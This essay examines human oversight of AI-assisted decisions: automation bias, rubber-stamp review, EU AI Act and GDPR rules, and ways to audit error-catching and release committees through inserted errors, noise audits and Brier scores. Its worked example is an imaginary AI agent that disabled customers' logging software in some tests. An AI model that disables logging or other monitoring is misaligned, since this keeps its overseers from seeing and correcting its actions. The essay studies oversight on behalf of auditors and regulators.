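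*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. Most experiments on oversight concern people in the loop.

### What an overseer needs

Suppose an AI system mistakes a family's one-off redundancy payment for a monthly salary and recommends that the council refuse them emergency housing because their income is too high. To catch and correct the mistake, the overseer needs time to open the file, enough knowledge to recognise the payment, and the authority to change the result. They also need information that doesn't come from the AI. If the screen shows only "income above limit" and a score, even an expert with an hour to spare would probably approve the refusal.

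Of the things reviewers need, time is the easiest to take away. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the system helped it pay for routine procedures faster. In Poland, job centres used an algorithm until 2019 to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they got. Staff could change the result but did so in only about 0.6% of cases. Critics said this was because staff lacked time, feared their supervisors and believed the computer was objective.

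An overseer can stop checking AI outputs without being told to. In the first month, the overseer reads every file and finds that the AI is nearly always right. The manager notices that reviews are going smoothly and raises the quota from 40 cases a day to 80. Accepting an output takes one click, while overriding it takes a form and sometimes an awkward conversation. The overseer also has to explain a wrong override but can blame the AI for a wrong approval. After a year of this, the overseer approves outputs as a matter of routine.

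Reviewers can miss a larger share of an AI's errors as it becomes more accurate, because people are worse at finding things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one". That seems right, since a better interface would do little to help a reviewer who has 80 files to read and a manager who dislikes overrides.

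### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Researchers knew of it from aviation long before current AI. It leads people to overlook problems the system fails to flag (errors of omission) and to act on its bad advice (errors of commission).

Someone who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake without the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes a better measure from a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues. Researchers record a person's judgement before showing them the AI's output, then count how often the person abandons a right answer for a wrong one.

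*Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail an experiment on mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

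| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The harm compared with having no AI at all was probably smaller than the drop, because the drop compares right suggestions with wrong ones, and right suggestions may have improved people's ratings. The researchers also made up the suggestions rather than using an AI, and a hospital would soon stop using a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

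Other experiments found that people follow bad advice, though not always so often. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made people much less accurate than they were without it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, then saw advice and could change their answer. One group followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the other in 9.0%. These rates may be lower partly because the tasks were very different from reading mammograms, but committing to an answer first may also have protected people. An employer could try this by hiding the AI's output on a sample of cases until the overseer has recorded a view.

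The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. The evidence is more mixed on the effect of time pressure, which may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing people the AI's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

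Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell automation bias from justified trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans at a large American health system as it introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less willing to overrule it. Over the same period, the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. Patient death rates stayed about the same, which is reassuring, but they wouldn't reveal a modest rise in missed clots.

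Overseers can also trust an AI too little. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an experiment in which 227 radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions. An auditor who looks only for excessive agreement would miss this problem.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, while others require that staff keep their discretion or that their involvement be meaningful. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies call for, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

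The second flaw, which is the more original point, is that promising human oversight can help a faulty tool get adopted and shift the blame for its errors. Suppose a vendor offers a city a tool that scores families for the risk of child neglect. Critics object that the scores are often wrong. The city replies that a social worker will make every final decision, and buys the tool. Without that promise, it might never have done so. If a child is wrongly taken into care, the vendor can say that its tool only gave advice, and the city can say that the social worker should have known better. The social worker is in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

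Green wants agencies to justify using any algorithm for a decision, and to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, before they adopt one. The public would then review both, and an agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. To test the oversight, an agency might have staff work through old cases with known answers, some with the tool and some without.

Human review makes AI-assisted decisions more accurate in some settings but not in others. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* compared readings at three centres with a reference standard. The AI alone made 43 errors and radiologists alone made 29, but radiologists and AI together made only seven. Most of the AI's errors were false alarms, while most of the radiologists' were missed clots. A hospital would still have to check whether its own staff did as well under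 their normal workload. By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a risk score didn't make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them.

Training and better design could perhaps fix oversight. If so, the agency should be able to show this in a trial, which is all Green asks for at that stage. A weak check is better than none if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, but not if the promise of a check got the algorithm approved.

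Green has more trouble answering the objection that unaided officials have never had to prove that they decide well. Caseworkers and judges also make biased and inconsistent decisions, so a strict burden of proof on new tools could protect a worse status quo. The trial should therefore include unaided staff, to test whether people decide better with the tool than without it. Oversight also has purposes other than catching errors. Someone facing eviction may reasonably want a person to hear their side, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

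The trial that justified adoption also goes out of date when the vendor updates the model or the manager raises the quota, because it tested an arrangement that no longer exists. Green's proposal therefore needs regular measurement after adoption, much as METR has to review each new generation of models.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use or follow it, and stop it safely. The article also requires that they be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system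 identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of this applies yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards were late.

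Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers, because automation bias also depends on design and context. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, decides how many cases each overseer gets and what happens to someone who overrides too often. Article 26 does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it doesn't specify how much time is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that a duty to make people aware of a bias is easy to enforce. A provider could put a warning in the manual, and a regulator would probably struggle to show that it hadn't worked.

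The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also relaxed a related duty. Deployers and providers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

### When human involvement is meaningful

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can avoid the rule by involving a person in the decision, so authorities and courts have had to decide when that involvement counts.

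The 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require oversight to be more than a token gesture. The overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automated result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. Under the UK regulator's guidance, the same may be true if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Green discusses both documents.

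This guidance rightly expects the organisation to produce evidence of real assessment, such as notes, requests for more documents or results from test cases. A high agreement rate proves little on its own, because an overseer should agree with an excellent AI nearly all the time. A regulator that punished agreement as such would also encourage overseers to reverse a few decisions at random.

Courts have examined whether human reviewers had a real part in a decision, not just whether they signed off on it. Drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud argued that software had made the decision. Uber answered that a team of employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a Dutch court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023, finding that the human involvement was not much more than a purely symbolic act, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications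 and knowledge the reviewers had.

The other case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a woman being refused a loan. SCHUFA said that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company can't escape Article 22 merely because an employee later in the process makes the final decision. Neither court set a minimum review time or a maximum agreement rate, so an organisation can't know in advance exactly how much human involvement is enough.

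### What an auditor can measure

The *override rate* is the share of outputs that the overseer changes. Organisations like it because their software already records it. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a workshop at which Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research observed that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what is most important, and the override rate is a good example of this.

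A second common measure is the share of overrides that were right, and calculating it requires re-examining them. An office that catches most of the AI's errors can score the same on both measures as one that misses most of them. Suppose two offices each review 10,000 cases and make 200 overrides, of which 180 are right. In the first office the AI made 300 errors, and in the second it made 1,000.

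| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 90% | 90% |
| Errors the AI made | 300 | 1,000 |
| Errors the overseers caught | 180 | 180 |
| **Share of AI errors caught** | **60%** | **18%** |
| Wrong decisions after review | 140 | 840 |

The last row adds the errors the overseers missed to the 20 good outputs they spoiled. The second office sends out six times as many wrong decisions as the first. Studying the overrides cannot reveal this difference, because the missing information is in the 9,800 cases each office accepted.

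An auditor can estimate the *share of AI errors caught*, the most useful number to have, by asking experts to decide a random sample of accepted cases afresh, without seeing the AI's output or the overseer's decision. With 300 cases from each office, the experts should find about four errors in the first office's sample and 25 in the second's. This is a few weeks' work for a small team. The method depends on experts being able to say what the right answer was, which is realistic for a blood clot or a miscalculated income but much less so for whether a job applicant would have done well.

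Review time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too short to be thorough. Someone who closes a 12-page file after nine seconds hasn't read it all, but someone who keeps it open for 20 minutes may have been doing something else. Other activity records are just as ambiguous. The software that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an AI alert to look at it. Radiologists who did this for 8% of alerts and those who did it for 45% both agreed with the AI about 81% of the time when it flagged a clot. The researchers suggest that the first group was bypassing the AI and the second was examining its findings closely.

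The most direct way to check whether overseers catch errors is to insert some deliberately. Airports have done this for decades. Software adds an image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then tells them it was a test. The mammogram experiment was in effect a test of this kind. A welfare office could add wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many the overseers catch.

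If the overseers catch 30 of 50 inserted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because inserting errors makes errors more common, and people are better at finding common things. Crude inserted errors are also easier to spot than the AI's own mistakes, so it's best to reuse real mistakes from the past. The office has to withdraw every test case before it affects anybody, and should tell overseers in general terms that it runs tests. It shouldn't discipline someone for missing two out of five test errors.

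These tests would help explain a pattern like the one in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data. If radiologists reject fewer of the AI's findings but still catch the inserted errors, they have probably learned when to trust it. If they also catch fewer of the inserted errors, they have probably stopped checking its findings.

### The radiologists who were right nine times in ten

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* reports that radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of more than 32,000 scans, and that nearly nine in ten of those overrides were right. It presents this as evidence that human judgement is valuable, but doesn't name the study. The figures match research at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026.

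*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) summarises a review of 32,501 scans that a tool made by Aidoc had checked for clots in the lungs. The radiologists and the AI agreed on 97.8% of the scans. Specialists examined the disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them. The figure was 85.6% where only the AI had reported a clot and 89.8% where only the radiologist had.

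An earlier analysis of the same number of scans from the same network was less favorable to the radiologists. In *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, Carey reported results that Shlomit Goldberg-Stein presented at a conference in December 2024. The radiologist and the AI disagreed on 708 scans, and the radiologist was right in 545 of them, or 77%. The AI was therefore right in nearly a quarter of the disagreements, compared with a ninth in the later analysis. Neither Carey nor Iversen explains the change. The overall agreement rate is the same in both analyses, so the difference probably comes from the experts' verdicts on a few hundred difficult scans.

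Even the better figure doesn't measure how often radiologists missed the AI's errors, which is what an auditor would most want to know. The specialists examined only the scans on which the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Each reading was either clot or no clot, so whenever the two disagreed and the AI was wrong, the radiologist was right. The study could therefore detect only the AI errors that radiologists caught. Any they missed are among the roughly 31,800 scans on which they agreed with the AI, and nobody rechecked those.

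The published rates imply that the radiologists corrected about 630 AI errors. If the AI and the radiologists were both wrong on one in 200 of the scans they agreed on, they shared about 160 more errors, and the radiologists caught about 80% of the AI's errors. If both were wrong on one in 50, the radiologists caught only about half. The radiologists' reported sensitivity of 99.2%, the share of clots they found, would also be too high if the count leaves out clots that nobody reported. Experts could narrow these estimates by rereading 1,000 of the agreed scans.

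"Overrode" may also be too strong a word. The radiologists had access to the AI's results, but the final reports don't show whether a radiologist who disagreed with the AI had looked at its answer and rejected it, or whether one who agreed had reached the same answer independently. Goldberg-Stein said the study did not measure diagnostic accuracy and couldn't fully measure the AI's influence on the radiologists. The figures also don't show what the radiologists would have found without the AI, or whether any patient did better.

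The nine-in-ten figure doesn't carry over to other tools either. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* covers 1,143 cases in which radiologists could consult an AI when looking for fractures, and they disagreed with it in 144. The AI alone was right in 1,075 cases and the radiologists in 1,067, so the radiologists were right in only 68 of the disagreements, or 47%. Those totals also leave no case in which both were wrong, which would be remarkable and suggests that the researchers counted any answer the two agreed on as correct.

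### Who should answer when there was no time to check

Green said, in remarks that Hindi reported in *Green* (2025), that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Suppose an overseer has to review 140 cases in a seven-hour day, or three minutes each, but a trial shows that a careful review takes 12 minutes. The overseer can review at most 35 cases properly, so whoever set the quota has in effect decided that at least three-quarters of the AI's outputs will go out without a proper check. If one of those outputs is wrong and someone loses their home, the employer should answer for it, because the overseer could not have prevented such errors by working harder.

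Holding overseers responsible may also help. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or their overall performance. An overseer who never has to answer for decisions has little reason to read the file. But accountability can make people more attentive only if they are able to pay more attention. The overseer with 140 cases would more likely respond by preparing better excuses or overriding whatever looks riskiest for them personally.

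Professional duties complicate this, because doctors and some other professionals have obligations that their employer can't cancel. In a case that didn't involve AI, a six-year-old boy died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in England in 2011. The junior doctor treating him was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed test results. A jury convicted the doctor of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. A professional tribunal took the hospital's failings into account and suspended the doctor. The High Court replaced the suspension with permanent removal from the medical register, but the Court of Appeal restored it in 2018. The case shows how far reasonable people can disagree about one overworked person's share of the blame.

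Overseers should at least be accountable for what they say they did. Someone who ticks "I have reviewed the full file" 140 times a day is making a false statement, even if the employer designed the form and the quota so that nobody could tick the box truthfully. A junior clerk who would lose their job by refusing deserves little blame, while a senior doctor who could have refused safely deserves more. A better form would let the overseer record "accepted without full review". Few managers would welcome that option, because it would produce a daily count of decisions that nobody had fully reviewed.

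An auditor can work out most of this from ordinary records. They can compare the quota with the time a careful review takes, find out who set it and on what evidence, and look for complaints. If an overseer wrote that three minutes was too short for a review and the manager replied that the target would not change, the manager made a decision about risk and should answer for it. If there are no recent complaints, the auditor should find out how the last person who complained was treated.

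## Why good judgement is hard to audit

An auditor can check whether an overseer caught a miscalculated income, because an expert can work out the correct figure, but nobody can look up whether a company should have released a model in June or waited until August. The auditor usually knows how the decision turned out, which distorts the verdict, and another competent auditor might reach a different one. The auditor also has few similar decisions to compare it with, and the people under review may have written their records with an auditor in mind.

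### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a 150-word account of a real event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence giving the outcome, which for most of them was false.

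Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons in the experiment, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect was largest for unlikely outcomes, which is a problem for anyone reviewing a rare accident.

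The students also rated how much each fact in the account mattered. Those who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", much more so than those who believed the Gurkas had won. An auditor reading old messages after an accident can make the same mistake. One engineer's remark about disabled logging looks like the crucial warning, and the auditor can easily forget the 40 other worries staff raised that month about things that never happened.

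Asking reviewers to ignore the outcome doesn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have foreseen. According to *I knew it all along*, the bias persisted in a later Fischhoff experiment even when people had heard about it and tried to avoid it.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success, with 890 people, and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, but did find a small effect when it pooled all its comparisons. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain when people read short stories about distant events. The evidence for a related bias is more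 consistent, and some of it comes from professionals judging work in their own field.

### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias* means rating a decision as worse because its result was bad. It can occur even when the reviewer knows exactly how risky the decision was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told 20 students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

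Each student had rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) therefore showed each of 692 people only one version. The gap was larger, with average ratings of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. It also appeared among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

Experts also let outcomes affect how they judge decisions. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points,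 and the opposite change raised it by 28.

A reviewer's written reasons may not reveal that the outcome influenced their judgement. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave 62 Dutch medical supervisors descriptions of how trainee doctors had reached a diagnosis. In one, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lungs. With a pass mark of 6 out of 10, the same reasoning passed on average when patients recovered (6.26) and failed when they didn't (5.25). Yet 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the reasoning and not the result, so anyone reading them would have thought that the supervisors were judging the process.

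The trainees had made the same mistake in both versions, so the lower mark may have been the fairer one. Outcome bias makes people too lenient about decisions that turned out well, as well as too harsh about those that turned out badly. An auditor who looks only at releases that went wrong will miss the careless ones that happened to go well, so the sample should include releases with good outcomes too.

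Real reviews of AI releases could be more biased than these experiments suggest. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* points out that a full case file gives a reviewer more places to find confirmation of a bad result than a short summary does. Vague measures of performance also seem to increase the bias. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' ratings of professional footballers after narrow wins and narrow losses. After a narrow loss, ratings dropped sharply and player turnover tripled. The bias was stronger where coaches had less complete objective measures, and reviewers of a release decision have very few such measures.

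Outcomes are still useful evidence in some cases. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is fair evidence when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. It is therefore reasonable to judge a company by its accidents if it keeps poor records. Results are also informative when there are many similar decisions. But if reviewers have a complete record of what the company knew, the result of a single release should change their opinion of the decision very little.

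### Concealing the outcome

The best remedy for both biases is to have reviewers judge the decision before they learn how it turned out. *Objective Determination of Standard of Care* (Semelka, Ryan and colleagues, 2010) tried this with a scan from a settled lawsuit. Four expert witnesses for the patient had identified three abnormalities that the original radiologist hadn't reported. The researchers mixed the scan with five others, to resemble an ordinary emergency caseload, and sent them to 31 radiologists who knew nothing about the lawsuit. Nobody reported two of the three abnormalities, but 19 of the 31 reported the third, so concealing the outcome doesn't automatically clear the person under review.

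One critic quoted in Yee (2010), *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony*, called such panels "impractical and naive" for the courts, where a jury hears one expert from each side. Some lawyers use a simpler version. Canadian Lawyer's *When radiologists get it wrong* advises lawyers to have their own expert read the scans before the expert learns what happened to the patient, partly because this makes the opinion harder to attack.

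A company could easily do this for its releases. Someone who won't take part in the rating assembles a file containing only what existed when the company approved the release. They work from a list of documents fixed in advance, because anyone choosing documents after an accident will tend to pick those that seem to foreshadow it. The reviewers receive this file along with, say, four files from releases that went well, so that they can't infer an accident from being asked. Each reviewer writes down a verdict and the reasons for it before learning the outcome. Reviewers may then change their verdicts, but the auditor keeps both versions and asks what justified any change.

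The method fails for famous cases such as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which any qualified reviewer would recognise within a page. A company can get around this by asking two or three people outside the project to rate the file on the day of the decision, when nobody knows the outcome, and sealing their answers. If it's too late for that, reviewers can at least try to see the decision as the person who made it did. *A Matter of Perspective* reports that taking this perspective improved evaluations of auditors' performance.

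### Noise audits

Reviewers who don't know the outcome may still disagree with each other. Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* reports a talk by Frederick Cheney, one of the researchers behind the experiment with anaesthetists. In another study by the same project, pairs of reviewers read the same insurance claims and judged whether the care had been appropriate. They agreed only slightly when the injury was temporary.

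The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues call unwanted variation of this kind *noise*, as distinct from bias, which pushes judgements in one direction. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a *noise audit*, which measures how far people disagree when they judge the same case. Managers write a few realistic case files. Employees assess them separately, all on the same day so that word doesn't get around, and without knowing that the exercise is about consistency. The noise index for each pair of employees is the difference between their answers divided by the average of the two. If one person values a claim at $600 and another at $1,000, the difference is $400, the average is $800 and the noise index is 50%.

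The best-known results come from an insurance company. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a strategy+business review of Kahneman's book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters assessing the same claim. At 55%, one underwriter might quote $10,000 and another $17,600. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives how much variation they would expect in expert judgements, and the median answer was 10%. In 2016, Kahneman and colleagues reported averages of 48% and 60% from two financial organisations. Employees with at least five years' experience disagreed about as much as everyone else.

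Measuring noise doesn't require knowing the right answer, so the method is well suited to release decisions. The table applies it to the imaginary AI agent that disabled customers' logging software in three of 200 tests. Five reviewers separately read the file as it stood before the launch.

| Reviewer | Verdict | Chance of a serious incident in three months | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | 1% | Few failures in testing |
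| B | Approve | 2% | The limit of 500 customers keeps any harm small |
| C | Approve | 2% | Customers would notice missing logs |
| D | Delay | 5% | No test lasted longer than an hour |
| E | Refuse | 10% | The alarm for disabled logging doesn't exist yet |

The average noise index across the ten pairs is 94%. An auditor can report that approval depended heavily on who was deciding, which the chief executive probably didn't know. The auditor can't conclude from this whether the release was right. The finding would be much more serious if all five had refused a release that the company approved.

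The reviewers' reasons are more useful than their percentages, because D and E each mention a fact that the others could check. If A reads about the missing tests and moves from 1% to 4%, the reviewers disagreed partly because they had noticed different facts. If A and D then agree on 4% but only A would still launch, they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. More evidence won't settle that, so the board should have set a limit beforehand.

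The reviewers must write their answers before they talk to each other, or the most senior or confident person will influence the rest. Averaging independent answers also reduces noise. In an interview reported in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman said that using 12 underwriters would eliminate noise but leave bias. In fact, averaging 12 independent judgements would cut the random variation to a bit less than a third, and averaging four would halve it. If all 12 reviewers trained at the same AI company, they may share a blind spot that averaging won't remove.

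Committees are also inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent some of its 2014 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) found that 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. This was better than chance, but not by much. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions. A release committee's unanimous support for a launch is therefore weaker evidence for the decision than the company may think.

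Some disagreement between experts comes from different standards rather than random error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of an AI's answers about mental health. Of the 170 answers that one expert gave a 4 for keeping appropriate boundaries, another gave 163 a 2. Both applied their standards consistently, and an average of 3 would have represented neither. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) found that some people who build safety tests see disagreement between experts as a defect to overcome, while others think that reasonable people have different ideas of safety. An auditor should therefore publish the range of verdicts along with the average.

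### Why a clean record proves little

A company might reply that its decisions have worked out well so far. Suppose its release committee puts the chance of a serious incident at 1% per release, but the true figure is 5%, and the first 20 releases pass without an incident. If each release has a chance *p* of a serious incident, the probability of *n* releases in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Record | Probability if the risk is 1% | Probability if the risk is 5% | What the record favours |
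|---|---|---|---|
| 20 releases, no incident | 82% | 36% | 1%, by 2.3 to 1 |
| 73 releases, no incident | 48% | 2.4% | 1%, by 20 to 1 |
| 20 releases, one incident | 17% | 38% | 5%, by 2.3 to 1 |

Twenty clean releases are therefore weak evidence that the committee is right. An auditor who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now be about 70% confident in the lower one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favor would take about 73 clean releases, or 22 years at one major model every 110 days or so. Even if the committee's 1% figure were right, an incident in that time would be slightly more likely than not. A single incident in 20 releases would leave the auditor about 70% confident in the higher figure, which is far from proof that the committee is wrong.

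The calculation assumes that one release's result has no bearing on the next and that the risk stays the same. Neither is quite true, since successive models share code, safeguards and staff. In the extreme case, a hidden fault is present in all 20 releases or in none, so 20 clean releases are no more informative than one. The ratio would then be only 0.99 to 0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the company would notice a serious incident.

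Medicine has the same problem even with far larger samples. Cooper describes a Danish trial of pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, with 20,802 surgical patients. Deaths to which anaesthesia had contributed occurred in only 0.034% of patients, so the trial would have needed about a million patients to show whether the device prevented them.

### Scoring smaller forecasts

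The solution is to have the committee forecast events that happen more often. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how accurate such forecasts are. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe, not by exaggerating or hedging.

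| Forecast made at launch | Probability given | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logging fix will be ready by 1 July | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| An outside tester will get past the filters within a month | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| More than 50 customers will complain in the first week | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| The company will have to reduce the agent's permissions | 20% | No | 0.04 |

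The average here is 0.145. An auditor can't conclude much about the committee from four forecasts, but ten per release would produce 200 over the same 20 releases. Even 20 can be enough to reveal severe overconfidence. Suppose the committee gives 20 separate problems a 10% chance each, and six occur. If its estimates were right and the problems were independent, six or more would occur only about 1% of the time. The auditor would have good evidence of overconfidence after two releases, when they could have learned almost nothing from the record of serious incidents.

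Scoring forecasts of the rare incidents themselves wouldn't work nearly as well. If the true risk is 5%, a committee that always says 1% can expect a Brier score of 0.0491, and one that correctly says 5% can expect 0.0475. Detecting a difference that small would take a very long time.

Someone other than the committee should choose at least some of the questions, because a committee that chooses its own can pick easy ones. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't compare two committees that answered different questions. A committee can also predict complaints well and catastrophes badly. But if it is repeatedly overconfident about small problems, the board has reason to distrust its estimate that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening.

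### Testing estimates against a reasonable range

Financial auditors regularly examine figures that have no single correct value. A bank, for example, has to estimate how much its borrowers will fail to repay. Under international auditing standards, the auditor can test how managers made the estimate, check what has happened since the accounting year ended, or work out a separate figure or range. The range should include only amounts that the evidence supports. If the bank has set aside $40 million for bad loans and the auditor's range is $50 million to $70 million, the bank's figure is too low by at least $10 million. A figure of $52 million would pass. But if the bank makes 15 such estimates and all of them fall at the end of their ranges that makes the bank look better, the auditor has to consider whether managers are biased.

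The auditor also compares last year's estimates with what happened, to learn how well the managers estimate and take that into account when reviewing this year's figures. Under the standard, this comparison isn't meant to call into question judgements that were appropriate given the information available at the time.

The same test works for parts of a release decision. In the imaginary company, the test results were compatible with about 30 to 400 cases of disabled logging a day among the first 500 customers. If the committee had told the chief executive to expect ten a day, the auditor could report that the estimate was well below that range, whatever happened after the launch.

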